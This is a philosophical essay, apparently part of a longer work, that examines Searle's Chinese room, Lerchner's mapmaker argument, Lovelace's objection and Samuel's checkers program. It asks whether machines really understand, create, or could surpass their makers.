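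His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, receives it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, most people say no, although the story doesn't include that detail. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained a general description of what happens in restaurants.

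Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first by shape, and a third, with more rules that tell him which symbols to hand back. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers. In time the rules become so good, and Searle so quick at following them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

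The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. His answers in the two languages are equally good, but he understands only the English stories. Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding, because he runs the program without understanding Chinese, and a computer running it has nothing that he lacks.

Searle lacks intentionality in Chinese, the property that makes a mental state about something. The belief that it is raining, for example, is about the weather. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, and says he understands French stories less well than English ones, and German stories even less well. But he thinks the computer, like a car or an adding machine, understands nothing.

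Searle assumes that the machine performs perfectly, so his argument gives no reason to expect machines to fail at any task. It also goes further than Block's lookup-table argument, which allowed that a machine with richer processing might be intelligent. Searle thinks he would learn no Chinese by following the rules, however rich they were.

### Three replies

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a larger system that includes the rules, the paper and the stores of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't, just as a person can understand a language that no single neuron understands. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He also finds it implausible that adding bits of paper to a person who doesn't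 understand Chinese could produce something that does.

Searle's answer assumes that if he doesn't understand Chinese, no system inside him can. This is doubtful, because one part of a system can do things that the rest of it cannot. For example, a laptop can run a program that imitates an old games console. That program can play the console's games, which the laptop's word processor cannot do. Similarly, a system running in Searle's head might understand Chinese even though the English-speaking person does not. Searle considers this possibility and replies that the English-speaking system knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. But whether the Chinese system knows more than that is the point in dispute, and asking the English speaker won't settle it.

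The size of a realistic program is another reason to distrust the intuition. Suppose the program is a language model with a trillion adjustable numbers that uses all of them for each token. To produce one token, Searle would have to do about two trillion multiplications and additions, which would take more than 60,000 years at one operation a second. Searle could say that speed is irrelevant in principle, and he may be right. But people have no experience of anything like this process, so their feeling that it could not contain understanding is weak evidence.

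Defenders of the robot reply imagine the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols have some connection with the things they stand for. Searle points out that they are conceding that manipulating symbols isn't enough by itself. He then imagines himself in the computer's place inside the robot, where some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera and some he sends out move the arms. He doesn't know this and just follows the rules, so he concludes that the robot has no mental states of the relevant kind. His argument has the same weakness as his answer to the systems reply, since defenders of the robot reply never claimed that the person inside would understand.

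In the brain-simulator reply, a program reproduces every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. If the machine doesn't understand Chinese, it seems that the speaker doesn't either. Searle responds by replacing the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes whose connections correspond to the synapses between neurons. The system produces answers in Chinese, but Searle thinks that neither the man nor the pipes understand anything. In his view, the program copies the pattern of firings but not the brain's power to produce mental states. He compares this power to lactation and photosynthesis, and says nobody expects a computer simulation of either to produce milk or sugar.

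Searle accepts that machines can think, because he counts brains as machines. He says that Martians might think with brains made of different stuff, and that a man-made machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He denies only that a program could be enough, whatever it runs on. But he doesn't say which powers matter or how anyone could tell whether a silicon chip has them, so his argument leaves open whether some future computer hardware might have them.

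Searle admits that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide range of situations, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with mental states. But he would stop doing so as soon as he learned that a formal program explained its behaviour.

### Whether computation depends on an observer

In his first reply to the systems theorists, Searle also made an argument that he later developed into a much stronger claim. He observed that one can describe a stomach as processing information, with food as its input. If the right inputs, outputs and program were enough for understanding, he said, it would be hard to deny that stomachs understand. He held that the information in both the stomach and the Chinese room exists only for the people who interpret it, so one cannot separate the two cases by saying that the stomach deals with food and the room deals with information.

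In a 1990 lecture and a book two years later, Searle extended this point to computation itself. In the Chinese room argument, he had accepted that the computer manipulates symbols but denied that they mean anything to it. He now argued that it manipulates symbols only from the point of view of an observer. A physical description of a computer includes voltages but no zeros or ones, and a voltage counts as a "1" only because somebody treats it as one. Searle suggested that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules would match the structure of the program.

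The philosopher David Chalmers and others have replied that such a match is too easy to find. A real word processor has to respond correctly to whichever key someone presses. An observer can pick out molecules in the wall whose movements happen to match one session of typing, but those movements would not have changed to match if the typist had pressed another key. Computation, they argue, requires a causal structure that determines how the system would respond to other inputs, and walls don't have the causal structure of a word processor. Searle accepted that a stricter definition might rule out the wall, but he still thought that whether any physical state counts as a symbol depends on an observer.

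Even if Searle is right, this makes little difference to what a machine can do. An observer may refuse to call Deep Blue's output chess moves, but an opponent who treats it as chess moves will probably lose. The machine's physical structure determines which state comes next, however people label the states. Searle's point is more relevant to meaning, because if symbols have meaning only for users, the machine seems to have nothing to understand. The second form of the simulation objection concerns whether a machine's purposes are also borrowed from people.

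### Storms, sums and pain

Simulated storms are the usual illustration of the third premise, but other examples give different results.

| Case | What the program produces | Is it a real case of the thing? |
|---|---|---|
| Storm | Numbers describing wind and rain | No, because nothing gets wet. |
| Digestion | A description of food breaking down | No, because the food stays whole. |
| Multiplication | The product of two numbers | Yes, if getting the right product by a reliable method is multiplying. |
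| Chess | Legal moves in reply to an opponent's | Yes. |
| Proving a theorem | A series of statements | Yes, if each step follows from what came before. |
| Conversation | Replies that depend on what the other person wrote | Yes as an exchange, but perhaps not as an exchange between two minds. |
| Pain | Cries, complaints and descriptions of pain | The output does not settle it. |

Storms and digestion are physical processes that change physical things. A program that simulates them only describes them, so simulated rain cannot water a field. Multiplication, chess and proof, however, consist of relations between symbols, which can be pencil marks, beads or voltages. A program that produces the right output in the right way is therefore doing these things, not just describing them. When it works out that 17 times 24 is 408, it has multiplied the numbers, and an engineer can use the result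 to build a bridge.

The phrase "in the right way" excludes answers that are right by luck and simulations that copy the wrong features. A program that printed the same number for every multiplication problem would sometimes be right without multiplying. An animation of a mathematician writing at a blackboard contains a real proof if every line follows from the previous ones, but not if the writing is gibberish.

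Some defenders of the objection would deny even that a computer multiplies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains that on the weak AI view, a computer that seems to calculate is only doing "as-if" calculation. Searle says that his desk adding machine has calculating capacities but no intentionality. If calculating requires knowing that "4" stands for four, the machine does not calculate. But it still does everything an accountant needs it to do, so the disagreement is about the meaning of "calculate" rather than the machine's abilities.

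Denis (2026), in *Conversing with a Conversational Agent*, also contrasts storms and flight simulators with multiplication and chess, and argues that conversation belongs with the latter. He imagines a researcher who submits a hypothesis to a language model, which raises an objection and then reformulates its argument when the researcher challenges it. Each contribution depends on the one before, and by the end the original problem may have changed. A book can also change a reader's mind, but its text doesn't change in response to the reader's questions. Denis concludes that the conversation is real, but he doesn't claim that the model understands or is conscious.

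He accepts that something may be missing when a language model converses. A person who makes an assertion can be held to it, and a person who makes a promise takes on an obligation. A language model can produce the words of a promise without being bound by it, or the words of an apology without feeling remorse. This suggests that a model can really do some parts of conversation but may only imitate others. It can give a user a real answer to a question about tax law, but its apology may not be enough if she wants someone to be sorry.

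Pain is the hardest case for anyone who judges a machine by its output. People can scream without being in pain, as actors do, or be in pain and unable to show it, as some paralysed patients are. Pain matters because of how it feels, and a program could report pain perfectly whether or not it felt anything. A good simulation of pain behaviour would therefore not show that a computer feels pain, though this argument doesn't prove that it can't.

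Calling a machine's intelligence "artificial" does not decide which group it belongs to. The philosopher John Haugeland distinguished simulated diamonds, which are a different material that looks like diamond, from synthetic ones, which are real diamonds that people have made. Artificial intelligence could be artificial in either sense. The comparison shows that a man-made thing need not be fake, but it doesn't show that machine intelligence is real. Chemists know what diamond consists of and can test a stone, whereas the dispute about machines is partly over what intelligence consists of.

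Dennett drew a similar distinction between wine and vodka. A perfect chemical copy of Château Latour is still a fake because the name belongs to wine from one estate, whereas vodka is real vodka whoever makes it. He accepted that a simulated hurricane won't get anyone wet, but denied that this settles what to say about minds. In reply to Searle's comparison with lactation, he suggested that the brain produces control of the body, not a substance like milk. A program can also produce control, as when a simulated pilot's outputs move the flaps and rudder of a real aircraft and so really fly it.

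In a 1981 dialogue about the Turing test by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, one character argues that a simulated hurricane does its damage inside the simulation, to simulated people and houses, so the floor of the computer room is the wrong place to look for water. This is a reasonable point, but it helps critics of machine thinking as much as defenders, because a critic can reply that a simulated person has only simulated thoughts. Language models give defenders a better case, because their answers help or mislead real people.

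### Lerchner's mapmaker argument

The claim that machines only simulate minds attracted new attention in 2026. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, offered what he regards as a proof that no program can produce consciousness. He works at Google DeepMind, but the paper gives his own views, not the company's. His argument begins with the usual account of what it takes for a physical device to carry out a computation. Suppose that the device goes from physical state p to p′, while the computation goes from logical state A to A′. The device carries out this step if there is a mapping f such that

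f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′.

For example, p might be a pattern of voltages in a calculator that stands for "2 + 2", and p′ a later pattern that stands for "4". Lerchner asks where the mapping and the logical states come from, and answers in five steps.

1. The physics of a chip is continuous. Its voltages may settle into stable ranges, but nothing in physics labels a range "1".
2. A physical process counts as computation only if someone divides its states into a finite set of symbols. An engineer treats 2.0 and 2.1 volts as the same symbol, although they are physically different.
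3. Whoever assigns the symbols must already have concepts for them to stand for, and concepts come from experience. A person forms the concept of red by seeing red things and picking out what they have in common.
4. Computation therefore depends on a conscious "mapmaker".
5. Since consciousness has to come before computation, computation cannot be what produces it.

He illustrates the second step with a device that goes through a fixed series of voltages. Under one mapping the series is a melody, under another it is the same melody played backwards, and under a third it is a stream of share prices. The voltages are the same each time, so he thinks physics alone cannot determine which computation is taking place.

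Another argument is about causes. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything hurts, and it would switch the same way if its symbols meant nothing. By contrast, Lerchner thinks a person's pain is a physical state that can make her say "I am in pain". He defines simulation as manipulating physical tokens to track the relations between concepts, and instantiation as reproducing the physical process itself. For example, a graphics chip can simulate photosynthesis in detail without making any glucose.

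Lerchner's conclusion is about consciousness and sets no limit on performance. He expects artificial general intelligence to be a "highly sophisticated, non-sentient tool", and says that AI flawlessly simulates the rules by which people combine concepts. He allows that a machine might be conscious because of its physical make-up, which need not be biological. But he denies that a program has real concepts, and says that thinking is not the processing of empty symbols. If thinking requires concepts in his sense, his argument rules out thought as well as feeling in a program, even one that solves every problem put to it.

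Other writers reached similar conclusions. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, defend Lerchner but show that much of his case has precedents, including the slogan "the map is not the territory", which Alfred Korzybski published in 1933. They also point out that Searle's answer to the robot reply anticipated Lerchner's. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, start instead from the theory that experience is fundamental and a living body is the necessary sign of a conscious subject. They conclude that AI is "at best a functional mimic", but readers who don't already accept the theory have little reason to accept that conclusion.

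### Objections to the mapmaker argument

One of the objections Lerchner anticipates is that consciousness might emerge from complex computation as wetness emerges from many water molecules. He replies that wetness emerges from the physical behaviour of the molecules, whereas computation is only a description of physical behaviour, and that making a description more complicated doesn't turn it into the thing it describes.

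This is true of descriptions, but many of his opponents think that consciousness comes from the physical process we describe as computation, in which parts affect one another. An engineer may need concepts to call a process "addition", but the process can take place without her, just as a river can exist without a mapmaker. The first four steps of the argument concern what it takes for something to *count* as computation, and they do not show that the process itself depends on anyone's experience.

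Another objection is that neural networks work with continuous quantities instead of symbols that someone has defined. Lerchner answers that computers store these quantities as floating-point numbers, which come from a finite set that engineers specified. He adds that even with an analogue chip, someone would have to decide which physical states count as a readout. He is right that neural networks run on digital hardware, so an argument against all computation would apply to them too. But his answer doesn't work against someone who thinks the physical process matters rather than the readout.

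The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini defines computation by how a mechanism works, without reference to meaning: a device computes if its parts have the function of handling distinguishable states according to a rule. Lerchner replies with the example of the melody, arguing that someone still has to say which states belong together. Bishop and Nasuto add that someone has to decide where the system ends, and that physical facts don't settle this. But people also have to decide where a heart ends and the blood vessels begin, and hearts pumped blood before anyone made that decision. Choosing a boundary can change how we describe a mechanism without making the mechanism depend on us.

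Lerchner also rejects the idea that a body would make a computer conscious. He grants that sensors can connect a robot's symbols to things in the world, which answers part of the worry about meaning behind the robot reply. But sensors turn light and heat into numbers, a program manipulates them, and motors turn the results into movement. He compares the robot to a weather model, which doesn't become the atmosphere by receiving live measurements.

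He then argues that if running a program on a chip produced experience, the chip's material would have to be capable of consciousness whatever program it ran. This doesn't follow. Changing the program changes the pattern of currents in the chip, so the same chip goes through a different physical process. If consciousness depends on the physical process, one program might produce the right kind of process and another might not.

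The claim that concepts require experience is also open to dispute. Alex Bogdan, in a reply to the paper, objects that this claim comes close to settling the matter by definition. Lerchner says that a program sorting data into clusters without human help may find what all red things have in common, but that without an experience of red, its result is only an address in a mathematical space. This explains how he uses the word "concept", but it is not independent evidence that a system without experience can't have one. A person blind from birth can know a good deal about red, for instance that it is closer to orange than to green, and it would be odd to say that she has no concept of it.

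Neurons, too, are physical things without labels, so brains also seem to need a mapmaker. Lerchner argues that this mapmaker is the whole living organism, whose metabolism sorts a continuous environment into distinct states, and not a little observer in the head who reads the neurons. But then at least one physical system can sort its own states without an outside observer. The important question is whether a machine could do this too or only a metabolism can, and analysing the word "computation" cannot settle it.

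In his best-known argument on the other side, Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals in the same way. The person's behaviour stays the same throughout, and Chalmers finds it implausible that her experience would fade while she went on describing it normally. Lerchner replies that neurons are living cells that also exchange chemicals and hormones with the body, so chips that copied only their electrical signals would remove the physical basis of experience. He compares such chips to a mechanical heart, which pumps blood but does not release a real heart's hormones.

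This reply is in some tension with his view that pain causes people to report pain. If the chips kept all the patient's behaviour the same, she would go on saying "I am in pain" with no pain causing it. He could say that chips would never preserve behaviour perfectly, or that the same words can have different causes. The second answer is consistent, but it means that reports of pain are not good evidence of experience in anyone whose insides we have not examined.

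The mechanical heart also shows that a device can do one of an organ's jobs without doing the others. Similarly, a machine might really solve problems, as brains do, without feeling anything.

### What the objection covers under each meaning of "intelligence"

On the goal-achievement definition, the third premise is false. A system that proves theorems and wins at chess achieves those goals, and Legg and Hutter count understanding only if it affects performance. The premise is also false on the definitions based on human abilities, learning efficiency and adaptation. They all concern what a system does or how efficiently it learns to do it, and Searle's argument assumes from the start that the machine performs as well as anyone could want. Chen's definition is partly an exception, because it requires a system to benefit from its predictions. If only something with feelings can benefit, a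 machine without them would not be intelligent, however well it predicted.

Block's view requires a certain richness in a system's processing. The Chinese room gives no reason to think a program can't have this, since the story doesn't limit how rich the rules are.

If intelligence requires understanding in Searle's sense, meaning that the system itself must know what its symbols mean, the objection applies and the Chinese room is a serious argument for it. But the argument shows only that the man doesn't understand Chinese, which defenders of the systems reply don't dispute. The objection would be stronger if someone identified the causal powers that produce understanding and showed that computers lack them.

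The comparison with storms is most plausible if intelligence requires consciousness, because feeling may depend on a physical process that a program only describes. But neither Searle nor Lerchner has proved that it does. Both allow that some man-made machines could be conscious, and their opponents can reply that the right program would give a machine the physical organisation that consciousness requires.

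The question about cognition can also be separated from the one about consciousness. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, identifies cognitive properties, such as believing that voles are mammals, with a brain's input-output properties, or how the signals it sends out depend on those it has received. A system with the same input-output properties as a human brain would then have the same beliefs, whatever happened in between. Pelczar treats consciousness as something further, which accompanies these properties only because of a law of nature. He thinks the law would make such a machine conscious too, but someone could accept his account of belief, reject the law, and hold that the machine really thinks but only simulates feeling.

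## Whether the human maker is the real creative agent

The second form of the simulation objection is that a machine never deserves the credit for what it does, even if it really multiplies or really plays chess. The credit belongs to its maker, just as the skill in a puppet's dance belongs to the puppeteer even though the puppet really dances.

1. Everything a machine does follows from a design, data and goals that people supplied.
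2. Whoever supplies these is the creative agent behind what the machine does.
3. The intelligence that a machine shows is therefore human intelligence.

The three steps concern where a machine's intelligence comes from, not how much of it there can be. They don't by themselves show that no machine could be more intelligent than humans, though people often draw that conclusion. To reach it, they also have to assume that nothing people make can be more capable than its makers.

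### Lovelace, Wiener and Samuel

The English mathematician Ada Lovelace gave the objection its best-known form in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to "originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In the same notes, she suggested that it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between musical sounds in a form it could work on. Her objection concerned where the music would originate, not how good it would be. Coeckelbergh (2016), in *Can Machines Create Art?*, links her remark to the romantic idea that an original work has to express something inside its maker.

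Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), rejected the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He based this on checkers programs that clearly outplayed their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. People who had played against the programs told him that they showed originality in their tactics, and even in how they weighed one strategic factor against another.

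Samuel, who had written the IBM checkers program, replied in the journal Science four months later. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his reply. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, the intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that it derives from them using the programmer's rules. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed had to believe either that magic exists or that human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines. He evidently considered both absurd. But many scientists and philosophers think that human actions have wholly physical causes, and few of them conclude that human intelligence belongs to someone else.

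The objection still has influential defenders. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence published by two Vatican departments in January 2025, describes AI as a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it. According to the note, human intelligence belongs to a whole person, who has a body, lives in relationships and seeks the truth. Thomas Fuchs, a psychiatrist and philosopher at Heidelberg, similarly argues that nothing is a problem for a computer, so strictly speaking people solve problems by using one. Neither view depends on machines performing badly. If a computer designed a better aircraft than any engineer could, Fuchs could still say that people had designed it with a computer's help.

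### What Samuel put into the checkers program

Knowing how the program worked makes it easier to judge how much of its skill came from Samuel. It looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions it could reach, and chose the move that led to the best score if the opponent also played well. It could not look ahead to the end of the game because, Samuel estimated, a complete search would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices and take 10²¹ centuries at three choices every billionth of a second.

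The score of a position was a weighted sum,

score = piece advantage + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆,

where each x measured how far one side was ahead in some respect, such as control of the centre, and each w said how much that mattered. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, gave the program the rules, a sense of direction and a list of features that might be relevant. He did not specify the weights, or even whether a feature was good or bad. There were 38 features on the list, and the program worked out for itself which 16 to use at any time.

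It learned partly by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after each move, while Beta kept the same ones for a whole game. Alpha compared the score it had given the board at its last move with the score from a further look ahead. If the first score was 4 and the second was 7, the features in Alpha's favour had probably deserved more weight, and those against it less. When Alpha won, Beta took over its weights. The program treated three defeats as a sign that Alpha was on the wrong track and drastically changed Alpha's formula.

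Samuel reported that after the first series of tests, which lasted 28 games, the program was approaching the level of a better-than-average player. In a second series, with an improved method, the program detected after 13 or 14 games that many features had started with the wrong sign, so it had been treating advantages as drawbacks or the reverse. Samuel had refused to supply standard openings or other human advice on how to play well. He had also failed to define some of the concepts that experts seemed to use, and had found some of his own features more or less by accident.

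Samuel's checkers program depended heavily on him. It could not invent new features, because he knew of no satisfactory way to make it do so. After 28 games, it had not learned to win with two kings against one in a double corner. Samuel also set its goal. If he had reversed the sign of the piece advantage, the program would have played "give-away" checkers and improved only at losing its pieces.

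Samuel supplied the rules, the goal, the list of features and the method of learning, but not the weights, because he didn't know them.

### Origin, credit and ability

"Nothing comes out which has not been put in" could be a claim about causes, about credit or about ability.

As a claim about causes, it is largely true and can even take an exact form. Suppose that a program p, with no random steps, turns some data d into an output x. Then

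K(x) ≤ length of p + length of d + c,

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and c is a constant that depends only on the choice of programming language. In other words, the shortest description of the output is hardly any longer than the program and the data together. If the program uses random numbers or plays against outsiders, these count as data too.

But people often don't know what follows from something they have written. A few lines of code determine the trillionth digit of π, but the person who types them may not know what it is. A program can also have a skill that its author lacks. A short program containing the rules of checkers and an instruction to search every line of play to the end would play perfectly if it had enough time. By the formula, perfect play contains almost no information beyond the rules, yet no human has mastered it. Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues began work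 on the game in 1989 and took until 2007 to prove that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw.

The argument's second premise, the claim about credit, fails for people. Michelangelo's parents gave him his natural gifts, a Florentine workshop trained him, and Pope Julius II set him the task of painting the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel. Between them they supplied the design, the data and the goal, but nobody thinks that they painted the ceiling. A defender of the objection can answer that Michelangelo was an agent and a machine is not. That may be true if "agent" means something richer than a thing that receives observations and chooses actions. But the premise was supposed to show that the machine is not the creative agent, so the defender cannot assume it. Coeckelbergh draws the opposite conclusion from the objection. He argues that when a program makes art, the human creates the code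 and the algorithm creates the work, much as people in some religious traditions are created beings who also create.

Lawyers can settle authorship by rule. The American computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register the copyright in a picture he said his program had made without human help. The US Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025 because American copyright law requires a human author. In Britain, a 1988 Act named the person who made the arrangements necessary for the creation of a computer-generated work as its author. In 2023 a court in Beijing recognised a man's copyright in an image he had produced by writing instructions for an image generator. The same picture might therefore have no author under one country's rule and a human author under another's, but this would not change the quality of the picture or the capability of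 the program that made it.

Read as a claim about ability, Samuel's sentence means a machine can't do better than its makers. Only this reading would rule out superhuman AI, and neither of the other two implies it.

| Case | Where the ability comes from | Who gets the credit | Can it outdo its source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A telescope | Its makers | The astronomer and the makers | Yes, it gathers far more light than an eye. |
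| A chess champion and her first teacher | Her talent, the teacher, other players and her own practice | Mostly the champion | Yes |
| Samuel's program | Samuel's methods and the games it played | Disputed | Yes, at checkers |
| Block's lookup-table machine | The people who wrote the replies | The people who wrote the replies | It can outdo any one of them, but never gives a reply that none of them thought of. |

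The lookup-table machine is the best case for the objection, since all its cleverness comes from its programmers. Even so, it could be better at conversation than any one of them. A large team may spend years on a reply that the machine delivers in seconds, and the best joke in the list may come from the funniest person on the team. Someone could believe that every machine only reproduces human thinking in this way and still expect one to do better than any individual human.

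### Samuel's argument for a ceiling

Samuel also argued for a ceiling. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reported that by then his program consistently beat him, but Samuel denied that this made it categorically superior to people. He said that it used nothing a person could not know, and that it won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in a few seconds a detailed but unimaginative analysis that would take a person years.

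That explains why the program won, but it doesn't diminish the victory. On the goal-achievement definition, a player who can do years of analysis before the clock runs out is better at the game, even if the analysis is dull. Wiener made a similar point when he said that machines could surpass people at tasks even without surpassing human intelligence.

Samuel's main argument was that teaching a machine to be intelligent seems to take a higher order of intelligence, "or at least of understanding", than the machine then shows. He expected future programs to rewrite their own rules and even to design more powerful machines, but he thought people would first have to show them how, which would take still greater understanding. He concluded that man, as the great originator, would remain superior to the machine.

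His own program is a counterexample to part of this. Samuel understood machine learning and the program did not, but it played checkers better than he did, using weights he had not known and, in many cases, whose signs he had not known either. So people can build a machine that is good at something without having the ability themselves, as long as they understand a method that produces it. Dog breeders needed even less understanding to produce bloodhounds, which could follow trails that no human can smell long before anyone knew how a nose works. An article in Creative Computing (1977) calls it simply wrong to conclude that a computer can behave no more intelligently than its programmer, or that the programmer can accurately predict what it will do.

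Human intelligence is a harder case for Samuel. If it evolved, a process with no understanding produced it, so an intelligent thing does not always need a more intelligent maker. Those who believe that God created human intelligence can reject this counterexample, but they would still need to explain why humans can never make anything more capable than themselves.

Samuel allowed one apparent exception, which was that people might some day build a machine as complex as the brain, and it might act independently of them. He thought the chance was about the same as that of every American having a heart attack on the same night, because nobody knew enough about how the brain's cells connect. Burck estimates that copying all the cells and connections would cost more than $1 quintillion, but his figures (10 billion cells at 5 cents each, with about 100 connections per cell at 1 cent each) come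 to roughly $10 billion.

The developers of today's neural networks got round the obstacle Samuel had in mind: they do not need a wiring diagram of the brain, because training sets the strengths of the connections. Samuel described this approach in 1959 and said it should lead to general-purpose learning machines. He put it aside because the networks people could build then were far smaller than an animal's nervous system. His confidence in the ceiling therefore rested partly on a practical limit that no longer holds. Experiments are needed to find out how far training on human work can take a machine beyond that work, and no argument about who made the machine can settle the question.

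### Surprises and stored answers

Turing discussed Lovelace's remark in 1950, before Samuel's program had learned anything. He said machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated carelessly what they would do. He expected critics to say that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and that the machine deserved no credit. He answered that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act.

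This is not his best reply, because a roulette wheel surprises people too. Surprise refutes the idea that a machine's maker must have thought of whatever it produces first, but it doesn't show that the machine did anything clever.

Turing's proposal for learning machines is more persuasive. He suggested writing a program that resembles a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one that imitates an adult's. The teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside the pupil. Turing also asked who could be certain that their own original work had not grown from a seed planted by teaching. If pupils deserve no credit for work that grew out of their teaching, few people have ever done anything original.

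Block offers a better way to decide whose intelligence a performance shows. If his lookup-table machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that exact pun, and that programmer deserves the credit. He compares the machine to a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies without being intelligent, but the person at the other end of a radio hears the question, whereas the programmers did all their thinking before the conversation began. Block accepts, however, that a machine that can learn and solve problems has its own intelligence, just as a person's intelligence is her own even if her parents worked hard to produce it.

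On this view, it matters who worked the answer out, not whether the machine stored it. One version of Samuel's program learned by rote, storing about 53,000 board positions with their scores and looking them up when they came round again. Like Block's machine, it looked up stored answers, but it had calculated the scores itself by looking ahead. When a three-move search ended at a stored position, that position's score already included three moves of looking ahead, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. Nobody at IBM had thought of those scores, so they could not have been copied from anyone's play.

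The same test gives mixed results for a language model. If a user asks for a Shakespeare sonnet and the model recites one, the wit is Shakespeare's. If the model solves an open mathematical problem, no person worked out the solution, although people discovered most of the mathematics it relies on. Much of what models write falls between the two, such as a standard proof adapted to a slightly new case. A good student's homework is often like this, and teachers usually have little trouble dividing the credit between the student and the textbook.

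### What counts as creative

The philosopher Margaret Boden defined creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable, and distinguished three kinds. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as puns and poetic images do. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an accepted style or set of rules, as a composer does when writing another fugue. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, so that people can have ideas that were previously unthinkable. Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A child who works out a well-known theorem for herself is creative only in the first sense.

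Machines have produced fairly clear examples of the first two kinds. In the 1990s a program called JAPE composed punning riddles, including one whose answer was "a cereal killer". AlphaGo's move 37 was exploratory, since it was new to experts but obeyed the rules of Go. Transformation is harder to assess. In the early 1990s the computer artist Karl Sims wrote a program that made random changes to the code that generated its images, so it could alter its own style in ways he had not foreseen. But people still judged the value of the results and chose which ones survived.

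Boden also broke Lovelace's challenge into four questions, which Coeckelbergh lists: whether computers can help explain human creativity, whether they could do things that appear creative, whether they could recognise creativity, and whether they could ever really be creative. Boden regarded only the last question as philosophical rather than scientific. Superhuman performance doesn't depend on its answer. A machine whose theories and designs were better than anyone's would change science and engineering even if philosophers decided that it only appeared creative.

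Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci tried to turn Lovelace's objection into a test in 2001. Their Lovelace Test involves a machine, its human designer and some output, such as a story. The machine passes if it meets three conditions:

1. It produces the output.
2. The output is not a fluke such as a hardware error, and the machine can repeat the process that led to it.
3. The designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the machine produced the output from its structure, its stored knowledge and its basic functions.

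Bringsjord and Ferrucci had themselves built a story-writing program, BRUTUS, and it failed, because they could explain how it wrote its stories.

Whether a machine passes the Lovelace Test depends largely on what counts as an explanation. The developers of a language model can say that training adjusted its connections until it predicted text well, but this doesn't explain any particular output. They usually can't trace why it produced one plot rather than another. The result also depends on how long they have to find an explanation. Wiener thought it might be true in principle that people can eventually understand any machine they build, but he pointed out that this could take much longer than the machine needs to finish its task. With enough patience, Samuel could probably have explained any move his program made, but he would still have lost the game. A model might pass the test in the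 year of its release and fail it ten years later, even if it hadn't changed, because researchers had better tools. The test therefore measures the designers' knowledge at least as much as it measures the machine.

In MIT Technology Review's *A philosopher argues that an AI can’t be an artist* (2019), the Harvard philosopher Sean Kelly argues that creativity requires more than novelty or inexplicability. A toddler at a piano may hit a new sequence of notes, but a community has to accept something as good before it counts as creative. Kelly's example is Arnold Schoenberg, who changed what people understood music to be by composing with twelve equal notes. The audience rioted at a concert he conducted in Vienna in 1913, and his work was widely accepted only later. Kelly grants that a program able to modify its own rules could write music as different from ours as Schoenberg's was from his contemporaries'.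 But he argues that listeners could not properly interpret it as a vision of what the world should be, because an algorithm is not a moral agent. He compares such a program to a monkey that types out *Othello* by accident.

The comparison with the monkey is weak, because a monkey that typed one masterpiece could not be relied on for another, while a program that regularly wrote good plays would not be doing so by luck. Kelly's requirement that a community accept the work is more plausible, but it makes creativity partly a matter of social recognition. If a composer dies unknown and becomes famous fifty years later, the music is no better than it was. Kelly also says that if people came to call machines creative, it would be because people had denigrated themselves, not because machines had outstripped them. Nothing a machine produced could then count against his view, so it gives no reason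 to expect that machines' work would be worse than ours.

Kelly offers one argument against superhuman ability, drawn from mathematics. Suppose a machine proves a great theorem. If experts can follow the proof, Kelly argues, the machine may deserve applause as a creative mathematician, but it has not massively surpassed them. If no expert can follow the machine's reasoning, Kelly holds that it isn't a proof, because proving something means proving it to someone.

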